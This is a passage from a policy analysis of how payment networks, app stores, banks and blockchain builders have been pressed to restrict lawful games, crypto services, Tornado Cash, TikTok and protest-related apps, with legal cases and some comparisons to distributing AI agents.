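The campaign against adult games started with *No Mercy*, a game available for a time on itch.io, an open marketplace for independent developers. Itch.io banned the game in April 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian anti-pornography group, complained to the payment companies and published an open letter to them on 11 July. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, changed its rules four days later, and itch.io hid all its adult games on 23 July, according to 404 Media, a technology news site.

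Steam's new rule bars "certain kinds of adult content" that break the standards of payment processors and banks. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports that Valve, Steam's owner, feared that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying any other game.

Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), stating that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had dealt with the processors and their banks instead. Valve told the processors that Steam tries to carry only games that are legal to distribute, but they rejected this, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors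 and adult content* (2025).

Both accounts can be true. Mastercard's rulebook (2025) makes each acquirer responsible for its merchants' conduct and liable to penalties when they break a rule, so an acquiring bank has reason to refuse a doubtful game before Mastercard has looked at it. Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is harder to accept, because its rules cover more than illegal sales. Its *Anti-Piracy Policy* describes a ban on any transaction that the company decides, "in its sole discretion", could damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand. Spilled.gg's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions* notes that Rule 5.12.7 also covers "patently offensive" material.

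Itch.io restricted far more lawful material than Steam did. Steam's staff approve every page before it goes up, so Valve could remove particular games. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which has more than two million pages, and its *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains that the company did not trust users' tags enough to identify the offending ones. It therefore hid every adult page from search and browsing without warning the creators. Dodds reports in *Financial companies shouldn't be in this position* that more than 20,000 titles disappeared in the wider purge, including *Mouthwashing*, a critically praised horror game about the consequences of rape. Some early reports overstated the removals. Itch.io's founder told PC Gamer, for its *Itch.io deindexes NSFW games*, that the award-winning *Consume Me*, which also seemed to have vanished, had been missing from search since 2018 for an unrelated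 reason.

Most of the hidden games stayed on itch.io, and buyers kept what they had bought. On 31 July, itch.io restored free adult games to its search results. Paid ones were slower to return because Stripe, one of itch.io's two main processors, would no longer handle adult sales (GamingOnLinux, *itch.io to reindex free adult content*, 2025), so itch.io began looking for processors that would. It permanently removed some pages, whose creators could reply to an email from its support staff.

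Beyond that, the shops and developers had little way to appeal. Under Mastercard's rules, a bank can ask a senior Mastercard official to review a penalty over one of its merchants. That provision doesn't give the merchant the same right, let alone a developer who sells through the merchant. Itch.io also said it was too small to push back. Losing PayPal would have left it unable to pay many of its creators, including those who had never made an adult game.

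Payment companies have put similar pressure on AI. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* lists image-generation models on Civitai, a site for sharing them, among the companies' recent targets. Users had made nonconsensual sexual images of real people with these models. 404 Media distinguishes the models, which had caused harm, from the games, which had not. A rule based on brand damage can apply whether or not the content has harmed anyone.

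### When official pressure becomes coercion

US law lets a private group such as Collective Shout lobby a card network as hard as it likes, but limits how government officials can pressure one. Two cases show where that limit is.

In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to the heads of Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a classified advertising site with an adult section. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. He told the card companies to "cease and desist", mentioned the federal money-laundering law and asked for a contact person within a week. Within days both companies stopped payments for all of Backpage's advertisements, although adult services made up only one of eleven categories.

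In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, Posner (2015) held for a federal appeals court that Sheriff Dart had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a company and try to persuade others to leave it, but he may not threaten them with legal penalties to suppress lawful speech. This applied even though Dart had no power over the card companies, since he could urge other agencies to act. Visa said in an affidavit that it had not felt threatened, but Posner gave more weight to an internal message in which a Visa employee said the sheriff's hints could "easily be taken for blackmail".

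The court also explained why companies as large as Visa and Mastercard gave in to a county sheriff. Backpage took in about $135 million in 2014, while the two card networks had combined net revenue of more than $22 billion. Their fees from the site were tiny compared with the possible cost of an investigation and bad publicity. The court ordered Dart to stop threatening payment companies but did not order the companies to resume serving Backpage. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018.

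Credit Slips' *How Backpage Is Different from Choke Point* (2015) objects that Posner assumed facts not in the record. The post also warns against applying his ruling to Operation Choke Point, in which payday lenders accused federal bank regulators of pressing banks to drop them.

The second case did involve a regulator, Maria Vullo, who supervised banks and insurers in New York. She found that some insurance policies offered through the National Rifle Association (NRA) were illegal. The NRA alleged that she then told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters urging the companies she regulated to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

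In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Courts ask whether the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action intended to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can count as such a threat, and the illegality of the insurance policies did not excuse the alleged threat. According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts often consider four factors: the official's tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

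Justice Sotomayor's opinion recognises the weakness of intermediaries that Posner had described. She wrote that they are often "less invested in the speaker's message" and so less willing to anger a regulator, in a passage quoted in The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*. But the ruling did not decide what Vullo had done. The NRA still had to prove its account, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out. In July 2025 an appeals court ended the claim for damages against her because it found that the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

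These rulings would give the maker of an AI agent only partial protection. They concern official pressure aimed at speech, and it is unclear how far a court would treat booking flights or testing a network as speech. They also don't stop a card network from dropping a seller for its own reasons. A seller who suspects official pressure may need internal emails to prove it, and Backpage got such emails only by suing.

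### Private discretion and "fair access"

There is a good case for letting payment companies choose their customers. The acquirer has to refund buyers when a merchant disappears, so high-risk sellers can pay fees of 10 per cent or more, while an ordinary shop pays under 2 per cent. A bank that had to accept every lawful business would take on risks that it could not easily price. Private companies can also act on serious harm before a court does, as Mastercard did with Pornhub, and they have their own interest in not profiting from material they find repellent.

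This argument is weaker for the networks than for individual banks. A merchant refused by one bank can try another, but few online shops can do without both Visa and Mastercard. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Backpage in court, argued that companies in this position hold tremendous power over what people can say online.

US policy has moved against such refusals. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which told federal regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance to banks. The order also told them to look for banks that had turned customers away over their politics, religion or lawful business. It required lenders in federal small-business programmes to seek out customers they had refused on those grounds, including those refused payment processing. Conservative groups and crypto firms that had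 lost bank accounts had pressed for the change. In October 2025 two bank regulators proposed barring their examiners from pushing banks to drop lawful customers over reputation, and the Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026.

These measures are aimed at regulators and banks, and mostly don't affect the card networks' brand rules. The Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in 2025, would cover the networks too. It would forbid them to deny service for political or reputational reasons to anyone who obeys the law. Mastercard could no longer refuse a lawful game or AI agent to protect its brand, though it could still refuse illegal pornography. A government that wanted the networks to refuse a particular agent would first have to make selling it unlawful, because a private request would no longer be enough.

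## Crypto: exchange apps removed, bank accounts closed and software sanctioned

A crypto exchange is a company through which customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. Like other online businesses, it needs app stores and banks. Some crypto software needs neither, because it runs on a shared network and no company operates it. Regulators have tried to restrict both exchanges and software, with very different results.

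### India's notices to nine exchanges

In March 2023 India extended its anti-money-laundering law to crypto exchanges, which then had to register with the government's Financial Intelligence Unit. Quartz reported that the duty depends on what an exchange does, not where it has offices, so it also covered foreign companies with Indian customers. On 28 December the unit sent notices to nine foreign exchanges: Binance, KuCoin, Huobi, Kraken, Gate.io, Bittrex, Bitstamp, MEXC Global and Bitfinex. It also asked the IT ministry to block their websites, according to a finance ministry release carried by NDTV.

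Apple removed most of the nine apps from its Indian store within two weeks. Bloomberg's *India Widens Curbs on Offshore Crypto Exchanges Like Binance* (2024) cites unnamed people who said the IT ministry had directed the removals in an unpublished request. Apple also removed OKX, which had received no notice, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Apple Removes Several Offshore Crypto Exchanges From India App Store* (2024). Bitstamp had received a notice, but its app was still in the store when AppleInsider published *Apple removes nine cryptocurrency apps from India App Store*. OKX had not registered either, so its removal may have been consistent with the rule's aim, but it had no published decision to challenge.

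Removal mainly kept out new customers, since existing ones still had the app. That is a serious loss for a growing exchange, and two of the biggest soon complied. KuCoin registered in March 2024 after paying a fine of about $41,000. In June the intelligence unit ruled that Binance had kept serving Indian clients without meeting its legal duties (FIU-IND, 2024). Binance paid about $2.25 million, registered, and was back in the Indian app stores by August. OKX left instead, telling its Indian customers to close their accounts by the end of April.

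The app removals probably helped persuade KuCoin and Binance to comply, but India was also blocking websites and threatening fines. Binance had pleaded guilty to US money-laundering violations in November 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, so it already had strong reasons to cooperate with regulators.

It is unclear how many users moved to Indian exchanges. Quartz thought that domestic apps could not simply replace the foreign ones. Many traders had switched to foreign exchanges after July 2022, when India began taking a 1 per cent tax from each crypto sale, because those exchanges mostly did not deduct it. These traders had a reason to look for a way around the block.

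### The Philippines and South Korea

In April 2024 the Philippine Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked Google and Apple to remove Binance's apps from their Philippine app stores. The SEC's *SEC moves to remove Binance app in Google, Apple app store* (2024) cites a threat to Filipino investors' money as the reason. The regulator accused Binance of breaking local securities law and urged customers to close their positions.

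However, Binance could not apply for a licence of its own. BitPinas' *Just In* notes that the central bank had stopped taking applications from crypto companies in 2022. Removing Binance's apps could keep Filipinos away from it, but could bring it under supervision only if it bought a company that already held a licence.

In July 2021 South Korea's financial intelligence unit warned foreign exchanges serving Koreans that they had to register, and a year later it reported 16 of them to criminal investigators. The Financial Services Commission's *KoFIU Cautions Virtual Asset Users against Unregistered Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2022) lists the evidence that they were seeking Korean customers: Korean-language websites, promotions aimed at Koreans, and an option to buy with a credit card.

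At least two of the 16, KuCoin and MEXC, were still serving Koreans in March 2025. That month Google blocked them and 15 other exchanges at the unit's request. Apple blocked 14 in April. Google's block was meant partly to protect customers, but it also cut off updates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google Blocks Access to Apps of 'Unregistered' Overseas Virtual Asset Operators*. Existing customers therefore kept an app that handles money but no longer got security fixes.

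KuCoin registered in India within three months of a notice but remained unregistered in South Korea for years. Registration is much harder in South Korea, where an exchange needs an information-security certificate and, if it trades in won, a partnership with a Korean bank that verifies each customer's name. App removal seems to make firms comply when they can do so easily. Where compliance is difficult or impossible, removal only blocks new users, and it does so incompletely because most exchanges also have a website.

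A company that sells a hosted AI agent would be in much the same position as these exchanges. It wants new subscribers and has an app that the app stores could remove, so a government could probably use the stores to pressure it into joining a licensing scheme, if the scheme was open to it.

### US letters asking banks to pause

The US dispute concerns banks. In 2022 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many of the country's smaller banks, told those banks to notify it before starting any crypto business. It then sent 25 "pause" letters to 24 institutions interested in crypto, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases documents on crypto supervision of banks* (2025). It asked them to hold off on crypto business, or not to expand it, while it reviewed their plans.

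The letters became public after Coinbase, the largest US exchange, backed a lawsuit for government records. In February 2025 the FDIC released 175 documents, including correspondence with other banks. Orrick's *FDIC releases documents on cryptoasset supervision and plans policy reevaluation* describes requests for more information, periods of silence and directives to halt crypto activity. Travis Hill, the agency's new acting chairman, had been a critic of its policy. In the FDIC statement on the release, he repeated his view that its approach had made the agency seem "closed for business" to banks interested in blockchains.

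Crypto companies and many Republicans saw the documents as proof of "debanking", meaning that regulators had pressed banks to refuse lawful customers. In January 2023, however, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and a third bank regulator had said jointly that they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any lawful type of customer, though they warned of fraud, volatile prices and sudden withdrawals. The exchange FTX had collapsed two months earlier. The regulators' worry about withdrawals was reasonable, since two banks with large deposits from crypto firms, Silvergate and Signature, collapsed that March.

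The pause letters show the FDIC discouraging banks, sometimes for months, from offering crypto products they wanted to offer, such as a way for customers to buy bitcoin. They are weaker evidence for the other complaint, that the agency had banks close the accounts of crypto companies. The FDIC may not have needed to ask for closures, because a bank that had waited months for an answer about its own crypto plans could easily decide, without written instructions from a regulator, that crypto customers were not worth the trouble.

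The FDIC's process was poor, even if its concern was sound. Its inspector general found in October 2023 that the agency had set no timetable for answering banks that received the letters and had not made clear what would end a review. An exchange in India could read the law it had broken and register, but a US crypto company that lost its bank account might never learn whether a regulator had played a part, because letters between banks and their supervisors are normally confidential. Even after the letters were released, the House Oversight Committee (2025) had to ask the FDIC for unredacted versions.

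The FDIC dropped the advance-notice rule in March 2025, some months before the president's order on fair access to banking.

### A program that nobody can switch off

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together, and anyone can see which address paid which. Tornado Cash hides that link. It is a set of smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run when someone sends them a transaction:

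1. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), to a contract called a pool and keeps a secret key.
2. Other users deposit the same amount in the same pool.
3. The user later uses the key to withdraw 1 ETH to a new address.

If the pool holds deposits from 1,000 people, an observer who guesses which of them made a withdrawal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. Each user's privacy therefore depends on how many others use the pool.

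The developers could at first change the pool contracts, but they gave up that power in 2020 in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). Since then nobody, including the developers, has been able to alter or remove the pools.

In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. Earlier sanctions had targeted people, companies and governments, but this time OFAC also listed the addresses of Tornado Cash's smart contracts.

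The ban covered lawful uses too. One of the six users who sued had donated to Ukraine's war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Another began using it after somebody connected his crypto activity with his home address. Willett cites an estimate that money laundering accounted for nearly a quarter of the funds sent to all such "mixers" in 2022. The rest was not necessarily lawful, but a complete ban on a service with that mix of uses would block a good deal of lawful activity.

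### What the sanctions did to its use

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity in the ETH pools before and after the sanctions, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
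| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |

The contracts worked as before, so the fall must have come from the people and companies around them. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline. They had been the easiest way to reach the pools, and although the code could run without them, most users had relied on them or on similar services, much as they would on an app store. Some large exchanges also began blocking transactions that involved the listed addresses, and many people presumably stopped because they did not want to break the law.

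Brownworth and colleagues also report that the amount held in the pools grew again after a rush of withdrawals. In every pool except the largest, the average amount was higher after the sanctions than before. They conclude that Tornado Cash remained viable as a privacy tool.

That conclusion may be too generous, because the earlier average includes 2020, when the pools were still filling up, and is therefore a low baseline. The largest pool, which takes deposits of 100 ETH and matters most to anyone moving large sums, held on average about 4,300 ETH less than before, while the three smaller pools together gained about 2,400 ETH. Large-scale launderers thus had less cover than before, while small users may have had almost as much. One might expect the opposite if the most determined users were also the hardest to deter, though the data do not separate criminals from other users.

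### One willing builder was enough

Ethereum has its own intermediaries. Companies called builders collect users' transactions into blocks, and a proposer, chosen at random each turn, picks one to add to the blockchain. A builder can leave out any transaction, and 12 builders made about 79 per cent of the blocks in the study, so in theory they could act as a chokepoint.

For the first year, most large builders did little to enforce the sanctions, and the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose. Their lawyers could reasonably have doubted whether OFAC had the power to sanction a program. On 17 August 2023, a federal district court ruled that it did. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks had stopped including the transactions. Because there was no new rule, Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to greater legal certainty.

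Yet most of the transactions still went through, because one company, Titan Builder, continued to accept them. In the study's regression, the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions was roughly 1.4 per cent before the ruling and about 0.2 percentage points lower after it. Excluding Titan and one smaller builder, the share fell by about 0.8 points, from 1.2 per cent. Users did not have to do anything to switch builders, because a transaction stays pending until a builder accepts it.

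If Titan, which made 10.6 per cent of blocks, is the only builder that accepts a transaction, the transaction waits on average for 1/0.106, or about 9.4 blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the wait is just under two minutes. A transaction needs only one builder to accept it once, so these refusals do it far less harm than refusal by 89 per cent of app stores would do to an app.

Brownworth and colleagues stress that the arrangement was still fragile because it depended so heavily on one company, Titan. If Titan had also refused, users would have had to rely on much smaller builders.

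Proposers behaved differently from builders. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a follow-up by two of the study's authors, looks at the ten largest proposers. The top two, which together had about 40 per cent of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did. None of the ten changed its policy after the court ruling. Blocks with these transactions paid 15 to 23 per cent less in fees, so the follow-up attributes the large proposers' behaviour to principle rather than money. Inertia could also explain it, because a proposer that always takes the best offer will sometimes get such a block unintentionally. The blockchain does not record the offers that a proposer turned down.

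### The Fifth Circuit and the delisting

The six users lost in the district court but won on appeal in November 2024. Judge Willett, writing for the Fifth Circuit, held that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Property is something a person can own, and an owner can stop others from using it. Nobody can stop anyone from using the pool contracts, so the court held that they are not property.

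*Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, explains why the court rejected the Treasury's other arguments. The court found that the smart contracts were not legal contracts, because there was no second party to agree to anything, and were not a service, because a service requires human effort. It also observed that the sanctions did not stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. It left Congress to fill the gap in the law and did not decide whether OFAC could sanction contracts that somebody can still change.

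The Treasury did not appeal. It took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025 and presented this as a matter of its own discretion, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) points out. Other mixers stayed on the list, according to *A Whirlwind of Change* by Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025).

KuCoin wanted Indian customers, so India could offer it a way back into the store in return for complying. The pool contracts need no customers or licence, and no one can make them comply. A government can only put pressure on the people and companies around them, which in this case stopped most use of the contracts but didn't change what they can do. Similarly, nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

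Authorities can act against developers more easily than against their code. OFAC (2025) kept Roman Semenov, one of the three founders of Tornado Cash, under sanctions when it delisted the program. In May 2024 a Dutch court had sentenced another founder, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted the third, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Prosecutions like these may deter other developers, but they cannot shut down the pools that the three men helped to build.

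## TikTok and other apps removed under government orders or pressure

Apple removed crypto exchange apps in India at the request of officials. In January 2025, Apple and Google removed TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, under a statute that the Supreme Court had just upheld.

### Duties on stores and hosts

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. Its supporters feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. Unless ByteDance sold TikTok within 270 days, the Act would bar companies from distributing, maintaining or updating the app in the United States through an app store, or providing internet hosting for it. The Act defines hosting to include cloud computing and domain name servers, according to the text reproduced in Counsel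 Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024).

The Act does not allow enforcement against individual users. A store or host that breaks it faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for each US user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. A store that supplied TikTok to a million people would risk $5 billion, and a host that served all 170 million would risk $850 billion, far more than any store or host earns from one app. ByteDance had a much lighter duty to give users a copy of their data on request, or pay up to $500 for each user affected.

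The Act covers every app from a ByteDance subsidiary under foreign control, whether or not anyone has shown that the particular app is dangerous. Apple removed 11 apps, including the video editor CapCut, the AI homework helper Gauth and *Marvel Snap*, a card game developed by a Californian studio and published by a ByteDance subsidiary.

For other owners, the president must first publish a notice and report to Congress on the threat. The service must also have more than a million monthly users and let them see content that other users post. A foreign AI agent that works only for its own user would probably fall outside that definition.

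### Out of the stores for 26 days

On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act did not violate TikTok's First Amendment rights (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*). The justices acknowledged how much the app mattered to its users but accepted that Congress had "well-supported national security concerns" about its data collection (quoted in Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*).

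The ban was due to begin on 19 January, President Biden's last full day in office. *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (Fitzhenry, 2025) reports that Biden had said he would not enforce it that day. This did not reassure the companies, and on the evening of 18 January TikTok shut down its US service and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. TikTok restored the service about half a day later, after President-elect Trump promised that its service providers would face no penalties.

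The hosts had accepted a promise Trump made before he took office, but Apple and Google waited for further assurance. On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. The department wrote to both companies on 30 January, but they still did not restore the app. Apple replied on 8 February and Google on 10 February. On 11 February Attorney General Pam Bondi answered that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them for the period (Bondi (2025), in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*). TikTok returned to both stores on 13 February.

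### What people could still do

People who already had TikTok could keep using it once the service resumed. Apple said that iPhone users could not update the app, reinstall it after deleting it, move it to a new phone or make purchases in it. People without the app could watch videos in a browser. From 7 February, TikTok also let Android users sideload the app from its website.

After TikTok returned, the internet company Cloudflare measured US traffic to it at roughly 10 per cent below its level before the shutdown. Some of that loss may have come from the half-day outage, which led people to try rival apps, and some from users who had deleted TikTok and could not reinstall it.

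Sensor Tower, a market research firm, counted about 52 million US downloads of TikTok in 2024, or about a million a week. At that rate, TikTok's 26-day absence from the app stores prevented about 3.7 million downloads, equal to about 2 per cent of its user base. Some of those would have been repeat downloads by existing users.

So for an app that people already have, *c* in the earlier formula starts close to zero. It rises as people replace their phones and old versions stop working. If people replaced their phones every three years, an app would lose about a third of its installed copies in a year. But the shutdown of TikTok's own service cut off nearly everyone in one evening, and a hosted AI agent could be cut off the same way.

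### A promise not to enforce a statute

A president cannot repeal a law by declining to enforce it. The Act allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. Trump made no such certification but kept renewing the order not to enforce the Act, and the stores kept carrying an app that the Act, on its face, required them to drop. AppleInsider observed that Apple had restored TikTok because of the promise of non-enforcement, not because the app had become legal.

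That left Apple and Google open to a lawsuit from a future attorney general. The government usually has five years to seek civil penalties, so the next administration, which takes office in January 2029, could still sue over downloads from 2025.

Bondi gave two reasons why the companies were safe from liability. First, she said her authority over all federal litigation included the power to give up claims. Second, she concluded in letters of 5 April 2025 that the companies had not violated the Act. Trump had determined that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his national security and foreign affairs duties, and Bondi concluded that the Act, "properly read", did not reach that far. The Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025) collects the letters.

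Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, doubts both arguments. A later administration would probably not be bound by the promise, and the Act is too clear to contain an unwritten exception for foreign policy. The second objection seems hard to answer because Congress wrote a narrow extension into the text. The companies would still have a reasonable defence, since a court might well refuse to penalise them for relying on the attorney general's written assurances. But they could not be sure of winning, and the potential penalties were enormous. Cloud and network companies had less to rely on, because in her April letters to Amazon, Microsoft and Fastly, Bondi found no violation but did not promise to give up claims.

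Neither Apple nor Google's parent company commented when the letters became public in July 2025, according to the reporter Charlie Savage. The companies may have judged that a lawsuit years later was less likely than immediate trouble with a president who wanted TikTok available. The arrangement gave him considerable leverage over them. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so for about a year both companies depended on the administration's goodwill to avoid penalties that could reach many billions of dollars.

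A new US joint venture took over TikTok in January 2026, a year after the deadline for a sale. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent stake that the Act treats as foreign control. The Act also rules out cooperation with the former owner on the recommendation algorithm, and the venture uses a version of ByteDance's algorithm that it retrains on US data. The Act lets the president decide whether a sale is sufficient, and Trump approved the plan in September 2025. The threat of removal changed who owned TikTok, but it is less certain that the sale ended the Chinese influence that had worried Congress.

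### VPN apps in China and Russia

A virtual private network (VPN) gets around website blocks by sending a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. A government that has VPN apps removed from app stores makes its website blocks harder to evade.

China requires VPN providers to hold a government licence. In 2017 Apple removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store, according to its letter to US senators Ted Cruz and Patrick Leahy, who had asked whether it was helping China censor the internet. VPN companies accused Apple of doing so. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said the company would rather not remove apps but had to follow the law wherever it did business.

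In July 2024 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, announced that Apple had removed 25 VPN apps at its demand. Apple told the developers that their apps contained content illegal in Russia. By September GreatFire, a group that tracks censorship, had found nearly 100 VPN apps missing from the Russian store. Some developers may have withdrawn their own apps, but the gap suggests the announced list was incomplete.

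Apple's defence is strongest for its removal of VPN apps in China and Russia, because both countries had restricted VPNs by law. Critics reply that Apple's control over iPhones makes censorship far more effective than a government could make it alone. An iPhone user in either country who cannot reach a foreign App Store has few ways to install a VPN.

### Hong Kong, 2019, and the Navalny app, 2021

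The app HKmap.live mapped reports of police and tear gas during the Hong Kong protests. Apple first rejected it, then approved it in early October 2019. Apple removed it within days, just after the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the company for carrying it. Apple said the Hong Kong police had confirmed that people used the app to ambush officers and to commit crimes where no police were present. The developers said they knew of no evidence for this, and US lawmakers from both parties asked Apple to reverse the decision. The map remained available as a website, which iPhone owners could add to their home screens (Tsai, 2025, *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*).

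Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team published an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party in their district. Russian courts had declared his organisations extremist in June 2021, and officials called the app illegal election interference. Apple and Google removed it on 17 September, the first morning of a three-day parliamentary election. Apple told the developers that the app was illegal in Russia. People familiar with the decisions told reporters that officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Navalny's allies called the removal political censorship.

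Existing copies stayed on people's phones, but much of the harm came from the timing of the removal. An election app is of little use after the election, so even a successful appeal would have come too late. The companies' decision can also hardly be called voluntary if their employees faced prison.

### ICEBlock and Eyes Up, 2025

ICEBlock let iPhone users mark on a map where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency. It had about 20,000 users in late June 2025, when CNN reported on it, and more than a million by October, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for the app's developer, Joshua Aaron. Apple removed the app from its App Store on 2 October. The same day, US Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple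 had done so.

The official reason for the removal was the safety of ICE agents. In September a gunman had fired on an ICE office in Dallas, killing two detainees, and the FBI's director said the gunman had searched for apps that tracked agents. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, and repeated this in a July 2026 letter to Representative Jamie Raskin. Raskin replied that there was "no evidence" the gunman had used such apps in the attack and asked for an independent review (Sellers (2026), in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*).

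Apple may have had its own reasons for removing ICEBlock. Tsai notes that it also bars apps that let users share the locations of drunk-driving checkpoints. By contrast, *No Kings, No Monopolies* (Sethi, 2025) points out that Apple's and Google's own maps let drivers report speed traps. Google had never carried ICEBlock but removed a similar app, Red Dot, reportedly because Google considered ICE agents a "vulnerable group".

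Aaron sued in December 2025. The government argues that he cannot show that officials, rather than Apple's own judgement, caused the removal. He replies that Bondi publicly took credit for it. He also says that threats of prosecution made him abandon an Android version, the obvious substitute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Aaron v. Bondi* showed no ruling by mid-November 2026.

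On 3 October, one day after removing ICEBlock, Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app it had approved months earlier that archives videos of ICE operations. Apple cited a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content". The app's creator, Mark Hodges, says that it gives no live locations and that his company checks videos before publishing them. If his description is accurate, this was overblocking, because an archive of past events does not show where ICE agents are now.

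Judge Jorge Alonso found in April 2026 that officials had probably violated the First Amendment. He wrote that they had demanded the removals and hinted at prosecution (WFIU and WTIU, *Federal judge grants injunction for ICE tracker sites*, 2026). His order used the wording from the Backpage case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Rosado v. Bondi*). In November the government agreed to make the order permanent (FIRE, *VICTORY*).

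The order binds officials but not Apple, which was not a party to the case. The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports that the government must tell Apple about the ruling. Apple had already rejected Hodges's appeal and remains free to keep the app out of its store.

### Two companies to persuade

Supporters of the TikTok law can argue that it was easy to carry out. Congress did not have to identify users, and when the deadline arrived, Apple and Google cut off the main source of new copies in one evening by removing the app from their stores. If a court or legislature decided that a particular AI agent was too dangerous to distribute, that decision could also be carried out quickly because so much app distribution goes through these two companies.

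Sethi sees a danger in officials being able to suppress the ICE apps by persuading one or two companies, and argues that they could not have done so if iPhone owners had a choice of stores. Sethi proposes a US version of the EU law that requires Apple to allow rival stores.

More app stores would help an app like ICEBlock only if at least one of them was willing to resist pressure to remove it. Titan Builder resisted in the case of Tornado Cash, but itch.io gave in to its payment processors because it was too small to fight them. A store that refused improper demands might also refuse legitimate ones, and a banned agent would need only one such store to remain available.

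Procedural rules also offer protection. Before TikTok was removed from the stores, Congress had voted in public, the companies had been given 270 days' notice and two courts had reviewed the law. ICEBlock's developer learned of the government's demand on the day Apple complied. Requiring officials to put removal requests in writing, publish them and give the developer a hearing would slightly delay lawful orders but make abusive ones much easier to challenge. Without such a rule, Eyes Up was removed in a day, and it took more than 13 months to get a permanent order against the officials.

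## Age limits: checks moved to app stores and operating systems

Removing an app from a national store keeps it from every new customer there. An age limit is harder to apply because the store has to know something about each customer to decide whom to refuse. The UK and Australia make websites and social media companies responsible for checking ages. Several US states have now given part of that responsibility to app stores and operating system providers.

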